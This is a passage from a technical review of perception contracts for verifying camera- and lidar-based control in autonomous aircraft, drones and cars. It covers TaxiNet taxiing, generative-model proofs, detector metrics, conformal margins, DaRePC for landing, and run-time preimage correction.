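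They also stopped assuming that distance and heading errors are independent, and counted them jointly. When the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight, TaxiNet's output is correct in 964 bright images and wrongly gives a left heading in 44. In dark images, it is correct in 499 and wrongly gives a left heading in 621.

The joint counts also show that TaxiNet cannot have a perception contract in this model, even one that covers only bright light. In 23 dark images and one bright one, the aircraft is on the line pointing right, but TaxiNet estimates that it is on the line pointing left. Under the 2023 controller, the aircraft would then turn further right and break the heading limit. The aircraft can reach this state by correcting a leftward drift, so any invariant must include it.

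To calculate what a change of light does, Watson's group define a scenario as a lighting condition that lasts a fixed number of steps, here 20. They summarise each scenario by two sets of numbers. The vector b lists, for each starting state, the probability of a violation during the scenario. The matrix A lists the probability of going from each starting state to each final state without a violation. Two scenarios in a row then have the summary

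A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second formula adds the probabilities of two ways to fail. The aircraft may fail in the first scenario, or it may get through the first, end in some state, and fail from that state in the second.

An example in the paper has two safe states. From state 1, the system stays in state 1 with probability 0.6, moves to state 2 with probability 0.2, and fails with probability 0.2. From state 2, it fails with probability 0.1. If the system starts in state 1 and the scenario runs twice, the probability of failure is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34.

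Computing the summaries for the taxiing aircraft and a few variations took 80 seconds, and combining them takes almost no time. The next table gives the probability of a violation over two scenarios, or 40 steps. In each column, the aircraft starts in the stated position with a probability of at least 90%, and the figure is the worst case over all starting distributions that meet this condition.

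| Light | Starts centred and straight | Starts in the middle three bins | Starts far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% | 21.5% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% | 61.3% |
| Mixed table | 30.7% | 46.2% | 39.9% |

The mixed table gives a 30.7% probability of leaving the taxiway from a good start, which is ten times the figure for a bright day and little more than half the figure for the dark. This average assumes that the light can change at random from one step to the next, which never happens, so it is a poor basis for approving the system.

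Starting position affects the chance of failure nearly as much as light does. On a bright day, an aircraft that starts on the far right is seven times as likely to fail as one that starts in the centre. Watson and colleagues can also start with a tolerable risk and calculate which starting positions meet it. An operator could then require one of those positions before switching the system on.

The order of light and dark is often unpredictable, so they also prove a rule that holds for any order. It resembles an inductive invariant, except that it restricts the probabilities of the states instead of the states themselves. Suppose a condition φ on these probabilities guarantees that the next scenario, bright or dark, fails with a probability of at most ε. Suppose also that φ holds again afterwards if the aircraft has not failed. Then k scenarios in any order fail with a probability of at most

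1 − (1 − ε)^k

For a mixture of bright and dark lighting, the group found a suitable condition with ε = 0.306. The bound on the probability of failure is then 52% for two scenarios and 84% for five, which is too high to be of much use. With bright light only, ε can be 0.01, and the bound for ten scenarios is 9.6%.

The rule is sound, but someone has to list the conditions and collect images for each. Neither table covers a wet taxiway at dusk, for example. The researchers also warn readers to take the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the model of the aircraft is so coarse. They hope to extend the method to gradual changes, such as fading daylight.

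### Assuming the worst of the network

The assumption-generation method needs no error rates. Păsăreanu and colleagues start with a model of the controller and the dynamics in which any estimate can occur at any time. An algorithm then marks the violations, traces them back to the estimates that cause them, and forbids only those estimates. This gives the weakest assumption and the rules that follow from it.

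The rules refer to the true position, which an aircraft in service doesn't know, so the group also derived an assumption that uses only the estimates. An onboard monitor can check this assumption and, if the next estimate would break it, stop the system before the controller acts on that estimate.

The monitor can recognise a dangerous estimate without observing the aircraft's position, because only perception is random in the model. The aircraft starts on the centre line and every command has exactly one result, so the monitor can calculate the position from the sequence of commands, a form of dead reckoning. With three distance bins and three headings, the monitor has seven internal states, one for each combination that the aircraft can safely reach.

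This is also its weakness, because wind and tyre slip on a real taxiway would soon make the calculated position unreliable. If dead reckoning were as accurate as the model implies, the aircraft would have little need for the camera. A monitor that allowed for wind and slip would have to forbid more estimates, and at some point might have to forbid all of them. Păsăreanu's group note that for some systems no assumption about the estimates alone can guarantee safety.

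PRISM confirmed that, within the model, the aircraft with the monitor never breaks either requirement. The method also works when the taxiway is divided more finely. With 101 distance bins, the monitor has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to compute.

The monitor's drawback is that it keeps stopping the aircraft. The group combined the monitor with TaxiNet's measured error rates and found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the drive gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. The same kind of hand calculation as before, using their published code, shows that when the aircraft starts centred and straight, the monitor stops it within two steps in nearly 8% of runs. Each of these stops replaces what would have been a violation, but an airline could not operate an aircraft that halts so often. The monitor only handles perception failures, so better perception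 is still necessary.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Both methods leave out the images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) included them by training a second network to generate what the camera would see. They worked on the same task with a much smaller perception network, which takes greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels. A Cessna with a camera on its right wing taxis at 5 metres per second along a runway at Grant County International Airport in the flight simulator X-Plane.

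The generator is a generative adversarial network. During training, one network learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images, while the second learns to tell them apart. The Stanford group trained theirs on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of the runway. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that account for other differences between images, such as how much of a painted dash is in view.

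The output of the generator has the same format as the input of the perception network, so the group joined the two into a single network. Its input is four numbers instead of 128 pixels, and a neural network verifier can handle that. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Divide the possible positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells, 16,384 in all.
2. For each cell, use the verifier to bound the steering angles that any generated image from that cell can cause.
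3. From these angles and the equations of motion, calculate a region that contains every possible next state, and note which cells it touches.
4. Follow the links between cells to find out which starting cells can lead off the runway.

The runway extends 10 metres to each side of the centre line. The group proved that an aircraft starting with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway from any position, except in cells near the edge where it points outwards, probably because it has no room left to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway within 10 degrees of straight reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and then stays there. Both results cover every possible run over unlimited time and involve no probabilities.

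The results hold for the generator's images. The generator often drew images with visible defects when the two extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so the group cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8 and proved nothing about values outside it. To find out how well the remaining images cover reality, the group used the verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce to each training image. They measured the distance in pixel values, where 1 equals changing a single pixel from black to white.

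This test is more thorough than looking at samples, and it revealed that an alternative generator had learned to draw only the gaps between the dashes. But the distances are not zero, and Katz and colleagues did not expect them to be, so, strictly, the proof may not cover even the images the generator was trained on. It would cover them if the verifier also allowed for small changes to each generated image. The group left this for future work, along with other weather and times of day.

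Later work has improved the two halves of the method separately. The verifier's bounds are somewhat loose at every step, and the looseness accumulates. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces the accumulated looseness by treating several steps of the drive as one network. With cells twice as wide and high as before, analysing two steps together still proved the aircraft safe three seconds into the drive, where the original method failed. The organisers of the annual verification competition have also adopted the combined generator and controller as a benchmark, and Ladner and colleagues list it for 2026.

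For the same runway, Akinwande and colleagues trained a model that reproduces unseen simulator images more faithfully than the generator used in the proof. Its structural similarity score is 0.904, compared with 0.849 for the generator, and the two models are almost the same size. They have not repeated the taxiing proof with the new model.

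## Object detection: when the error is a missed pedestrian

TaxiNet always outputs a distance and a heading, so engineers can compare each estimate with a true value. An object detector instead outputs a list of the objects it finds in an image, each with a box around it, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the list has no entry for that person, so there is no estimate to compare with the true position.

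### Why a bound on numerical error does not fit

The lists also vary in length. If three people stand by the road and the detector outputs four boxes, we have to decide which box belongs to which person before we can measure any error. The standard test on nuScenes, a large collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, pairs a box with a real object of the same class if their centres are close enough on the ground. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that the test repeats this matching with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres and averages the results. If a pedestrian's box is 1.5 metres off, the test counts a miss and a false alarm at the 0.5 and 1 metre limits, and a correct detection at 2 and 4 metres.

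The harm from a miss depends on where the object is. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) gives the example of a detector that finds two of the four objects in a street scene. Its recall, the share of real objects found, is 0.5 whichever two it finds, but missing the nearer vehicles could quickly put the car in danger.

Still, the estimates in a perception contract don't have to be numbers. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a standing pedestrian and needs 10 metres to stop. Its camera takes ten images per second, and the car brakes to a halt once it has detected the pedestrian. From 30 metres away, it can miss the pedestrian in 20 images in a row and still stop in time if it detects them in the twenty-first. The largest correct contract therefore permits any list of detected objects, except that the list must contain the pedestrian when the car has not yet begun to brake and the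 next image would come too late.

This contract is easy to write, but no known detector finds every pedestrian in every such image. A single miss in that state means no contract exists. The contract is also too lenient, because a detector that always reports a pedestrian satisfies it, and a car with that detector would never reach its destination. Researchers have therefore mostly replaced the condition on each image with a condition on error rates, and added a requirement against needless stops.

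### A car approaching a crosswalk

Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, modelled a road of 65 cells with a crossing place beside cell 57. A pedestrian, some other object or nothing at all is there, and it does not change during the drive. The car has three requirements:

- If there is a pedestrian, it must stop in cell 56.
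- If there is no pedestrian, it must not stop in cell 56.
- It must not stop anywhere before cell 56.

At each step, the car can change its speed by at most one cell per step. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the controller tries to stop the car in cell 56. If it reports another object, the controller slows the car to one cell per step, and if it reports nothing, the controller speeds the car up to its maximum speed.

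In an illustrative confusion matrix, the detector recognises a pedestrian with probability 10/15, mistakes the pedestrian for another object with probability 2/15, and reports nothing with probability 3/15. With these probabilities, the closed loop becomes a Markov chain, as in the taxiing study.

One case is simple enough to check by hand. A car that starts in cell 1 at speed 10 has to slow down at every step, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells, which brings it exactly to cell 56. For the first nine steps, "pedestrian" and "other object" both make the car slow down. At the last step, only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The probability of success is therefore

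(12/15)^9 × 10/15 = 0.089

or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, a misplaced decimal point.) Mistaking the pedestrian for another object does no harm in the first nine steps and breaks the requirement in the tenth, although the confusion matrix gives both errors the same probability. With so little room to stop, even a detector that was right 99% of the time would succeed in only 0.99^10, or 90%, of drives if each error kept the car from slowing.

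Designers of safety-critical detectors usually favour recall over precision, which is the share of reported pedestrians that are real. In this model, raising recall while lowering precision made the car stop more reliably for pedestrians, but also more often when there were none. The requirements forbid both failing to stop for a pedestrian and stopping without one, so maximising either measure alone does not satisfy them.

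### Counting what the planner needs to know

An ordinary confusion matrix gives every object equal weight. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis* (2023), by the same three researchers, changes it in two ways. It uses a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance, and it replaces the object classes with the facts the planner acts on: whether there is a pedestrian, an obstacle, both, or neither. If the detector finds one of three waiting pedestrians, the ordinary matrix records one success and two misses, while the new "proposition-labelled" matrix records one success, because the car stops for one pedestrian just as it does for three.

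In 85 nuScenes scenes, YOLOv3, a camera-based detector trained on other images, found 31 of the 152 pedestrians within 10 metres, or 20%. The new count is by image, and the detector reported a pedestrian in 27 of the 101 images that showed at least one in that range, or 27%.

With these matrices, the modelled car had only about a 20% chance of meeting its requirements at a maximum speed of 1, and a lower chance at higher speeds. Splitting the matrix by distance roughly doubled the probability at low speeds, and the proposition labels also raised it. Badithela and colleagues attribute the low figures to the choice of detector and the lack of tracking, which would carry a detected object over from one image to the next. With randomly generated matrices, the probability came close to 100% once the detector recognised more than 99% of pedestrians.

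The 2023 matrices leave out reports of objects that the annotators did not mark. The column for an empty road therefore contains 2,722 correct results and no errors, so the study provides little evidence of how often the car would stop for a pedestrian who isn't there.

Badithela's thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, repeats the study with a better detector, PointPillars, which uses lidar (laser distance measurements) instead of a camera. On 6,019 lidar scans, PointPillars found 64% of pedestrians within 10 metres and 60% of those between 31 and 40 metres away. The chapter's matrices contain no pedestrians beyond 40 metres. They do include false alarms, such as 369 reports of a pedestrian within 10 metres where annotators had marked none.

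Because lidar covers the full circle around the car, a missed pedestrian can go unnoticed when proposition labels are used. If one pedestrian stands in front of the car and another behind it, detecting only the one behind is enough to make "there is a pedestrian" true. Badithela therefore divided each distance band into patches about 2.5 metres wide, roughly the width of a car, and evaluated the labels in each patch. For the label "pedestrian only" within 10 metres, the share of correct results fell from 72% to 65%. The lower figure is more useful because the car has to know which way is clear. The resulting probabilities of safe behaviour are still far too low for such applications, which often demand a failure probability between one in a million and one in a billion.

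### Dividing the requirement by the controller

A developer who has not yet chosen a detector needs the reverse calculation, from how safe the car must be to how good the detector must be. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that does this. Each contract in Pacti pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component must meet when that assumption holds.

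Pacti can combine the contracts of two components into a contract for the assembly. Given the contracts for the assembly and one component, it can also compute the quotient, which is the weakest requirement on the missing component that makes the assembly meet its contract. Here the assembly is the car's software and the known component is the controller, so the quotient is the requirement on perception.

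Let P be the probability that the car behaves correctly towards a pedestrian, d the distance to the crosswalk, and T the share of pedestrians that the detector recognises. The system requirement, for distances from 1 to 10 units, is

P ≥ 0.99 (1 − 0.1d)

The controller's contract assumes that T is at least 0.6 and guarantees

P ≥ 1.58T − 0.622

The car meets its requirement if the guaranteed value is at least as high as the required one:

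1.58T − 0.622 ≥ 0.99 (1 − 0.1d)

Solving for T gives

T ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

together with the controller's own condition, T ≥ 0.6. The detector must recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and 71% at a distance of 5. Beyond about 6.7, only the 60% minimum applies. If one unit is a metre, as in Badithela's thesis, a detector with PointPillars' rate of 64% would meet this requirement only at distances of about 6 metres or more.

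The system requirement in this example is mild. It accepts an 11% chance of failure at a distance of 1 and sets no limit at a distance of 10. A requirement of P = 0.99 at every distance would have no solution, because T would have to be 1.02 and a detector cannot recognise more than 100% of pedestrians. This limit comes from the straight line in the controller's contract, which gives only 0.958 when T is 1, even though the controller was designed to succeed under perfect perception. Pacti works with linear inequalities, so Incer and colleagues calculated P for a sample of confusion matrices and fitted the tightest line below the results. That line is too pessimistic for very good detectors, and nobody has proved that it holds for matrices outside the sample.

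One labelled image can show that LaneNet breaks its contract, but the requirement on T applies to an average, so checking it takes a whole test set. Mitra and colleagues justify this choice by saying that non-probabilistic guarantees may be too strict for realistic settings.

### Consistency from one image to the next

All these matrices require labelled images. Another approach works without labels, by testing whether a detector's outputs are consistent over time. *Specifying and Evaluating Quality Metrics for Vision-based Perception Systems* (Balakrishnan, Puranic and colleagues, 2019) expresses such tests in Timed Quality Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions on a stream of detections. For example, a rule might require that any pedestrian detected with a confidence above 0.7 is also detected with a confidence above 0.6 in each of the next five images.

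A computer can check this rule on unlabelled video. The rule catches a pedestrian who flickers in and out of the list or is labelled a cyclist for one image. It misses a pedestrian whom the detector never reports, because the "if" part is never true and the rule holds automatically. It also misses a false alarm that persists long enough.

The logic can also require the detector to find a particular pedestrian, but Badithela and colleagues point out that the user then has to label the critical objects in each scenario. Such a requirement therefore needs ground truth. The 2021 paper adds that hand-written rules may not cover everything perception should do, because performance can vary greatly between scenes that look alike, for example when the angle of the sun changes.

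### Enlarging the boxes

When the detector does find a pedestrian, its error is again numerical, and engineers can compensate for it. Detection researchers usually measure this error by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) shows that a detection with a higher score can be less safe. Suppose the true box is 100 pixels wide. A predicted box of the same height that covers only 80 of those pixels scores 0.8, but a planner that treats everything outside the box as free space may hit the pedestrian. A box 200 pixels wide, also the same height, that includes the whole pedestrian is safe but scores only 0.5.

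They therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole labelled box. For each training image, they measure how much the predicted box would have to grow to contain the labelled one. In their example, the largest factors are 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, so the car's software enlarges every box by those factors. Each box then covers 2.28 times its original area.

To show that the enlarged boxes always contain the pedestrian in operation, the three Fraunhofer researchers wrote their argument in formal logic and checked it with a theorem prover. The proof needs four assumptions:

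1. Whatever holds for all training images also holds for all images in the operating conditions.
2. On the training images, the enlarged boxes contain the labelled boxes.
3. On the training images, the labelled boxes contain the actual pedestrians.
4. If A contains B and B contains C, then A contains C.

Their first draft had only the first two assumptions, and the theorem prover showed that these were not enough. The third assumption is easy to overlook, and a careless annotator can make it false.

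The proof depends almost entirely on the first assumption, which Cheng and colleagues themselves call extremely strong. As written, it applies to every property, including "belongs to the training set", so it can hold only if every image in operation was already a training image. The proof needs only the much weaker assumption that if the enlarged boxes contain the pedestrians in training, they also do so in operation. But that is almost the conclusion, and logic cannot provide evidence for it.

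The second assumption fails if the detector completely misses a pedestrian in even one training image, because there is no box to enlarge. The method handles only imprecise boxes, and the researchers leave other kinds of failure for later work.

### Margins with a stated probability

More recent papers set the enlargement by conformal prediction, which uses errors on earlier images to calculate a margin that will contain a new error with a chosen probability. In *TriCCOT* (2026), a detector for objects in space, each side of the box gets its own correction. If the boxes tend to sit too far to the left, the correction can move the left edge inwards and the right edge outwards, which a fixed factor cannot do. All four sides have to be right at once, so *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) divides the permitted failure rate by four. A 90% guarantee for the whole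 box then requires 97.5% for each side.

*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) reports results for a permitted failure rate of 30%. The corrected boxes often exceeded the required 70% rate of containing the runway, while ordinary detectors often cut part of it off despite good overlap scores. A 30% failure rate may be useful for comparing detectors, but it is far too high for a safety proof, and lowering it generally requires larger boxes.

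These margins can only be added to a box that the detector has predicted. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) deals with missed objects by guaranteeing, with a chosen probability, that an image has at least as many predicted boxes as real objects, "irrespective of their spatial accuracy". An image in which the detector misses the only pedestrian but puts a box around a lamp post would satisfy this guarantee. The method controls position and class separately, and its class guarantee mainly concerns the predicted box nearest to the real object.

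### Repeated misses and uncounted pedestrians

The contracts for detectors capture how often a detector reports the right kind of object at a given distance, and how much of a detected object its box covers. They omit how misses cluster in time, which may matter more for braking than the average rate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

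Suppose a detector misses 36% of objects in single images, as PointPillars does with nearby pedestrians. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing an object 14 times in a row is 0.36^14, or about 6 in 10 million. If the detector misses the same objects every time, for example because they are dark against a dark wall, the probability is 36%. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases. The Markov chains in the crosswalk studies assume independence, which makes them too optimistic when misses cluster. They also leave out tracking, which has the opposite effect, and the matrix doesn't show which effect is larger.

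A monitor can catch some of these misses while the car drives. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, 2026) compares the detector's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision network and rejects images where the two diverge. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the share of people found in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. The detector still missed about one person in six in the accepted images, and the car needs a safe response to the rejected ones.

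Another option is to judge perception by the braking it causes, which removes the need to match boxes with objects. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) does this on 155 simulated routes, each driven with three traffic patterns, and counts how often the car fails to brake when it must and how often it brakes hard without need. The method comes close to the crosswalk requirement and works with moving traffic. However, the result applies to the tested controller and routes, and *Check Your Blind Spots* presents it as a description of braking behaviour, not driving safety.

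Every error rate also depends on which people the annotators and the test rules count. The nuScenes test leaves out annotated objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, so a detector can get a perfect score while missing a pedestrian those sensors didn't register. The crosswalk studies assume that the pedestrian stands still and that the car knows where the detected object is. Their requirements don't cover a person who steps off the kerb after the car has passed its last safe braking point, even if the detector finds that person in every image.

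## Operating conditions and run-time use: landing aircraft and following cars

A perception contract covers a set of operating conditions E. In the lane-keeping and taxiing studies, the researchers chose those conditions in advance, for example day and dawn. Someone building a camera-based landing system would rather learn from the proof which conditions are safe. Li and colleagues designed an algorithm, DaRePC, to do this. It starts with a wide range of light and sun positions and narrows it until the safety proof succeeds.

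### Shrinking the conditions until the proof succeeds

DaRePC needs a set of starting states, an initial range of conditions, a safety requirement, and one nominal condition in which the system is safe from at least one starting state. It then works as follows:

1. Build a contract for the current conditions. The algorithm draws random pairs of state and condition, runs the perception module on each image, and fits a regression curve to the estimates. It then fits a radius around the curve so that a chosen share of the estimates, say 91%, lies inside. Both the curve and the radius depend on the true state.
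2. Put the contract in place of the perception module and compute the reachable set for each moment of the flight.
3. If the reachable set always stays inside the requirement, stop. The contract and the current conditions are the result.
4. If the reachable set lies completely outside the requirement at some moment, stop and report the starting states and conditions as a counterexample.
5. If it lies partly outside, split the starting states into two smaller sets, remove conditions in which the estimates are far from the truth, and return to step 1.

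Under two main assumptions, Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm always ends with one of the two results. The contract must approach the network's actual output as the range of conditions shrinks towards the nominal one, and the system must meet or break the requirement by some margin, however small. They checked the first assumption on 80,000 sampled images. After three rounds of shrinking, the new contract lay inside the original one, and after six rounds it was smaller still.

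Step 5 removes conditions based on the size of the perception error. A large error can be harmless if it is in the right direction, as in the toy car example, so DaRePC may remove conditions that the system could handle, and the remaining conditions are not necessarily the largest safe set.

### Light and sun on the approach

The main test was AutoLand, a prototype developed with industry partners for airports that lack expensive instrument landing systems. The simulated aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres, and descends at an angle of 3 degrees and a speed of 10 metres per second. Its state consists of three position coordinates, speed, yaw (the nose's angle to the side) and pitch (its angle up or down). A neural network marks known points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position, yaw and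 pitch from where those points appear.

The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes along the approach path that get smaller towards the runway. If it leaves a box, it has to abort the landing and try again, which is expensive. Li and colleagues varied the ambient light intensity from 0.2 to 1.2, with 1.0 as the nominal value, and the angle of the sun relative to the runway from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6 to 34 degrees).

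For starting positions in a block of air 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high, DaRePC found a safe set of conditions after 12 rounds. It removed many conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region near the nominal light level, with ambient light from 0.95 to 1.1 and the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, where glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find its points. With the sun at the same angles but ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, the system works because the sun makes up for the missing light. Approving all light levels between 0.6 and 1.15 would therefore have included the conditions with glare and excluded some usable darker ones.

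Simulated flights broadly match this map. All 30 flights under the approved conditions stayed inside the boxes, while eight of ten flights under the removed conditions left them. When Li and colleagues enlarged the starting block to 30 metres long and 40 metres high, DaRePC returned a counterexample instead. All 30 flights from the starting positions and conditions in the counterexample broke the requirement.

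The approved conditions still lack a complete proof, because the safety theorem requires every estimate to lie inside the contract and only 92.4% of the sampled estimates do. In the 30 approved flights, 29,590 of about 30,000 estimates (98.6%) lay inside the contract, leaving an average of about 14 per flight outside. One flight left the computed reachable set but stayed within the boxes. The boxes are evidently large enough to tolerate a few estimates outside the contract, but the proof does not account for this margin.

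The study also covers a narrower range of conditions than a real landing system would face. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a dataset and benchmark for such systems, defines their operating conditions by the geometry of the approach, the type of runway, the time of day and the weather. It allows approaches up to 3 degrees to either side of the runway's direction. At 2.3 kilometres this is 120 metres to each side, whereas the safe result for AutoLand covers starting positions up to 5 metres to each side. Li and colleagues mention a similar analysis with fog and rain but give no results for it.

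Their other study is of a small racing drone, with a 12-dimensional state, that flies through a series of gates. They simulated its camera with a scene model learned from photographs, and varied the fog and the ambient light. The drone's perception software combines the current image with earlier ones, so its estimate depends on how the drone got to its present position. A contract that depends only on the present state cannot express that dependence. The researchers therefore collected their samples along the planned path, where the drone's history is much the same each time.

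Perception was so sensitive here that the target was a contract containing only 70% of the estimates. After 23 rounds, DaRePC approved a roughly circular set of conditions around clear air and full light. All 20 test flights within that set were safe, and 19 of the 20 outside it were unsafe. The map of conditions is therefore informative even though more than a quarter of the sampled estimates violate the contract, but the evidence for it comes largely from the test flights.

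### Converging on the landing path

An aircraft that stays 5 metres off its path may satisfy an invariant that keeps it within a wide corridor, but it will not land well. The contracts in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) therefore guarantee that the aircraft approaches the path and then stays near it.

If the toy car's perception errors never exceed 50 centimetres and it starts 2 metres from the centre of the lane, it is at most 1.25 metres from the centre after one step, 88 centimetres after two and 69 centimetres after three. The bound keeps falling towards 50 centimetres, whatever the direction of the errors. This is a much stronger guarantee than "the car stays within 2 metres", which is also true.

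For the aircraft, the proof uses a Lyapunov function V, as in the lane-keeping studies. Let the target set contain all states in which V is at most some number c. Time is continuous here, so f(x, z) is the rate at which the state changes when the true state is x and the controller acts on the estimate z. The condition is

∇V(x) · f(x, z) ≤ −W(x)

for every state x outside the target set and every estimate z in M(x), where W(x) is positive. The left-hand side is the rate of change of V, so V must fall whenever the aircraft is outside the target, no matter which permitted estimate the controller receives. Once the aircraft is inside, it cannot leave, because V would have to rise above c at a point where the condition forces it to fall.

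In the landing study, V is half the squared distance from the planned position plus 5(1 − cos a) for each of the three angular errors a. The target set is V ≤ 6.48. Since 6.48 is half of 3.6 squared, an aircraft in the target set is at most 3.6 metres from its planned position. The network now estimates only the position, because gyroscopes measure the angles directly.

The synthesis resembles DaRePC. The algorithm learns a contract from samples and divides the states of interest into a fine grid. CROWN, a tool that bounds the output of a function over a whole range of inputs, then calculates the highest possible rate of change of V in each cell. If this rate is negative in every cell that reaches outside the target set, the algorithm accepts the contract. Otherwise it shrinks the range of conditions and learns a new one. This check doesn't need a reachable set.

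Some images came from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of light and sun angle as before. The others were Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with light varied from 0.6 to 1 and snow from 0 to 0.4. For both sources, the algorithm found a contract and a set of conditions in which the aircraft converges. These conditions again form irregular regions that simple upper and lower limits would not describe.

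The researchers set W to a constant, 0.001, and with this value the condition does not show that the aircraft converges before touchdown. An aircraft that is 5 metres off its path and points the right way has V = 12.5, so V has to fall by about 6 to reach the target. At the guaranteed rate of 0.001 per second this would take 100 minutes, and the whole approach lasts less than four. The aircraft probably converges far faster than that. A larger W would give a more useful guarantee but require more accurate perception.

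Conformance is again statistical, because the learning step only aims to include a chosen share of the estimates.

### From an estimate back to the possible true states

All of this happens before the vehicle moves. Mitra and colleagues point out that the contract can't also serve as an on-board alarm for estimates that fall outside M(x), because looking up M(x) requires the true state x.

The contract can, however, be read backwards. The preimage of an estimate z is the set of all true states for which the contract permits z:

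M⁻¹(z) = { x : z is in M(x) }

If conformance holds, the preimage always contains the vehicle's true state. The proof takes two lines:

1. Let x be the true state and z the estimate that the module produces there. By conformance, z is in M(x).
2. By the definition of the preimage, x is therefore in M⁻¹(z).

Suppose the toy car's contract permits errors of up to 50 centimetres, and the estimate is 1.2 metres right of centre. The car is then somewhere between 0.7 and 1.7 metres right of centre, and its controller can choose a steering command that is safe for every position in that interval.

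The toy car's largest correct contract, which was the best choice for the offline proof, is nearly useless on board. It permits all estimates from 2x − 4 to 2x + 4, so the preimage of an estimate of 0 runs from −2 to 2 metres, which is the entire lane. At run time, the car needs the tightest contract that still contains the network's errors.

### Acting on the riskiest state

Miao and colleagues use preimages to correct a car's perception while it drives. In CARLA, a driving simulator, their car follows another vehicle and has to keep its distance and stay in the lane. YOLOv8n, a small object detector, finds the vehicle ahead, LaneNet finds the lane, and a depth camera helps convert both into distances. Miao (2024) described the method and reported the same main result in an earlier master's thesis, *Safe Autonomy*.

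In the first of the correction's two parts, a Bayesian neural network learns the preimage directly from recorded pairs of estimate and true state. Its weights are random, not fixed as in an ordinary network, so repeated queries with the same estimate give different answers, which together form the set of possible true states. Miao's group trained it on about 5,000 pairs from three hours of driving in 20 kinds of weather.

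A risk function J then picks the most dangerous of the states in that set that are also in the invariant R, and the controller acts as if the car were in that state. For example, if the vehicle ahead could be 15 to 25 metres away, the car brakes as if it were 15 metres away.

Safety follows if the controller is safe with perfect perception and if any command that keeps the car in R from one state also keeps it in R from every state that is no riskier according to J. By conformance, the true state is in the preimage, so the chosen state is at least as risky as the true one. The controller's command is safe in the chosen state, so it is also safe in the true state.

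The property is natural for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for an obstacle at 15 metres also stops for one at 25, but it can fail for steering. Suppose the toy car's preimage includes positions 1.9 metres left of centre and 1.5 metres right of centre. The left position counts as riskier because it is nearer to an edge, so the controller moves the car 95 centimetres to the right. If the car is really at the other position, it ends up 2.45 metres right of centre, outside the lane. A narrow preimage avoids the problem because it cannot contain such different positions. Miao and colleagues measure risk by closeness to the vehicle ahead, to the lane's edge and to a heading at right angles to the lane. They chose the weights of these terms by trial and don't prove that the resulting function has the required property.

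The tests of the correction covered three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, 54 scenarios in all. With perfect perception, every scenario ended safely. With YOLO and LaneNet, only the nine scenarios in clear weather ended safely. The other 45, all in fog and rain of varying strength, ended in a collision or with the car outside its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe (73%), and the nine clear-weather scenarios stayed safe.

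The 33 recovered drives took on average 2.8% longer than the same drives with perfect perception, and none took more than 5.2% longer. The car therefore did not recover simply by crawling along or stopping whenever its perception was uncertain. On one curve, though, the preimage grew so wide that the car steered much more sharply than it would have with perfect perception.

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 scenarios that stayed unsafe to failures of conformance. Their logs show moments in all 12 when the true state lay outside the learned preimage, so the theorem did not apply. Across all test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time. Because it failed to do so almost 9% of the time, some of the 33 recovered drives may also have had such moments, but the paper does not compare the two groups.

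Nine of the failures occurred with Pure Pursuit, a controller that steers towards a point some distance ahead, three with the Stanley controller, and none with a simpler geometric one. All three controllers used the same learned preimage. They may have taken the car into different states, where the preimage's accuracy differed, but the risk function could equally be at fault for some of the controllers. Giving the controllers the exact preimage, which a simulator can approximate, would help separate the two explanations.

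### A quadcopter that measures again

When the preimage is large, a vehicle can brake for the worst case, but one that can wait may do better to take another picture. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, built a real quadcopter that does this when it lands.

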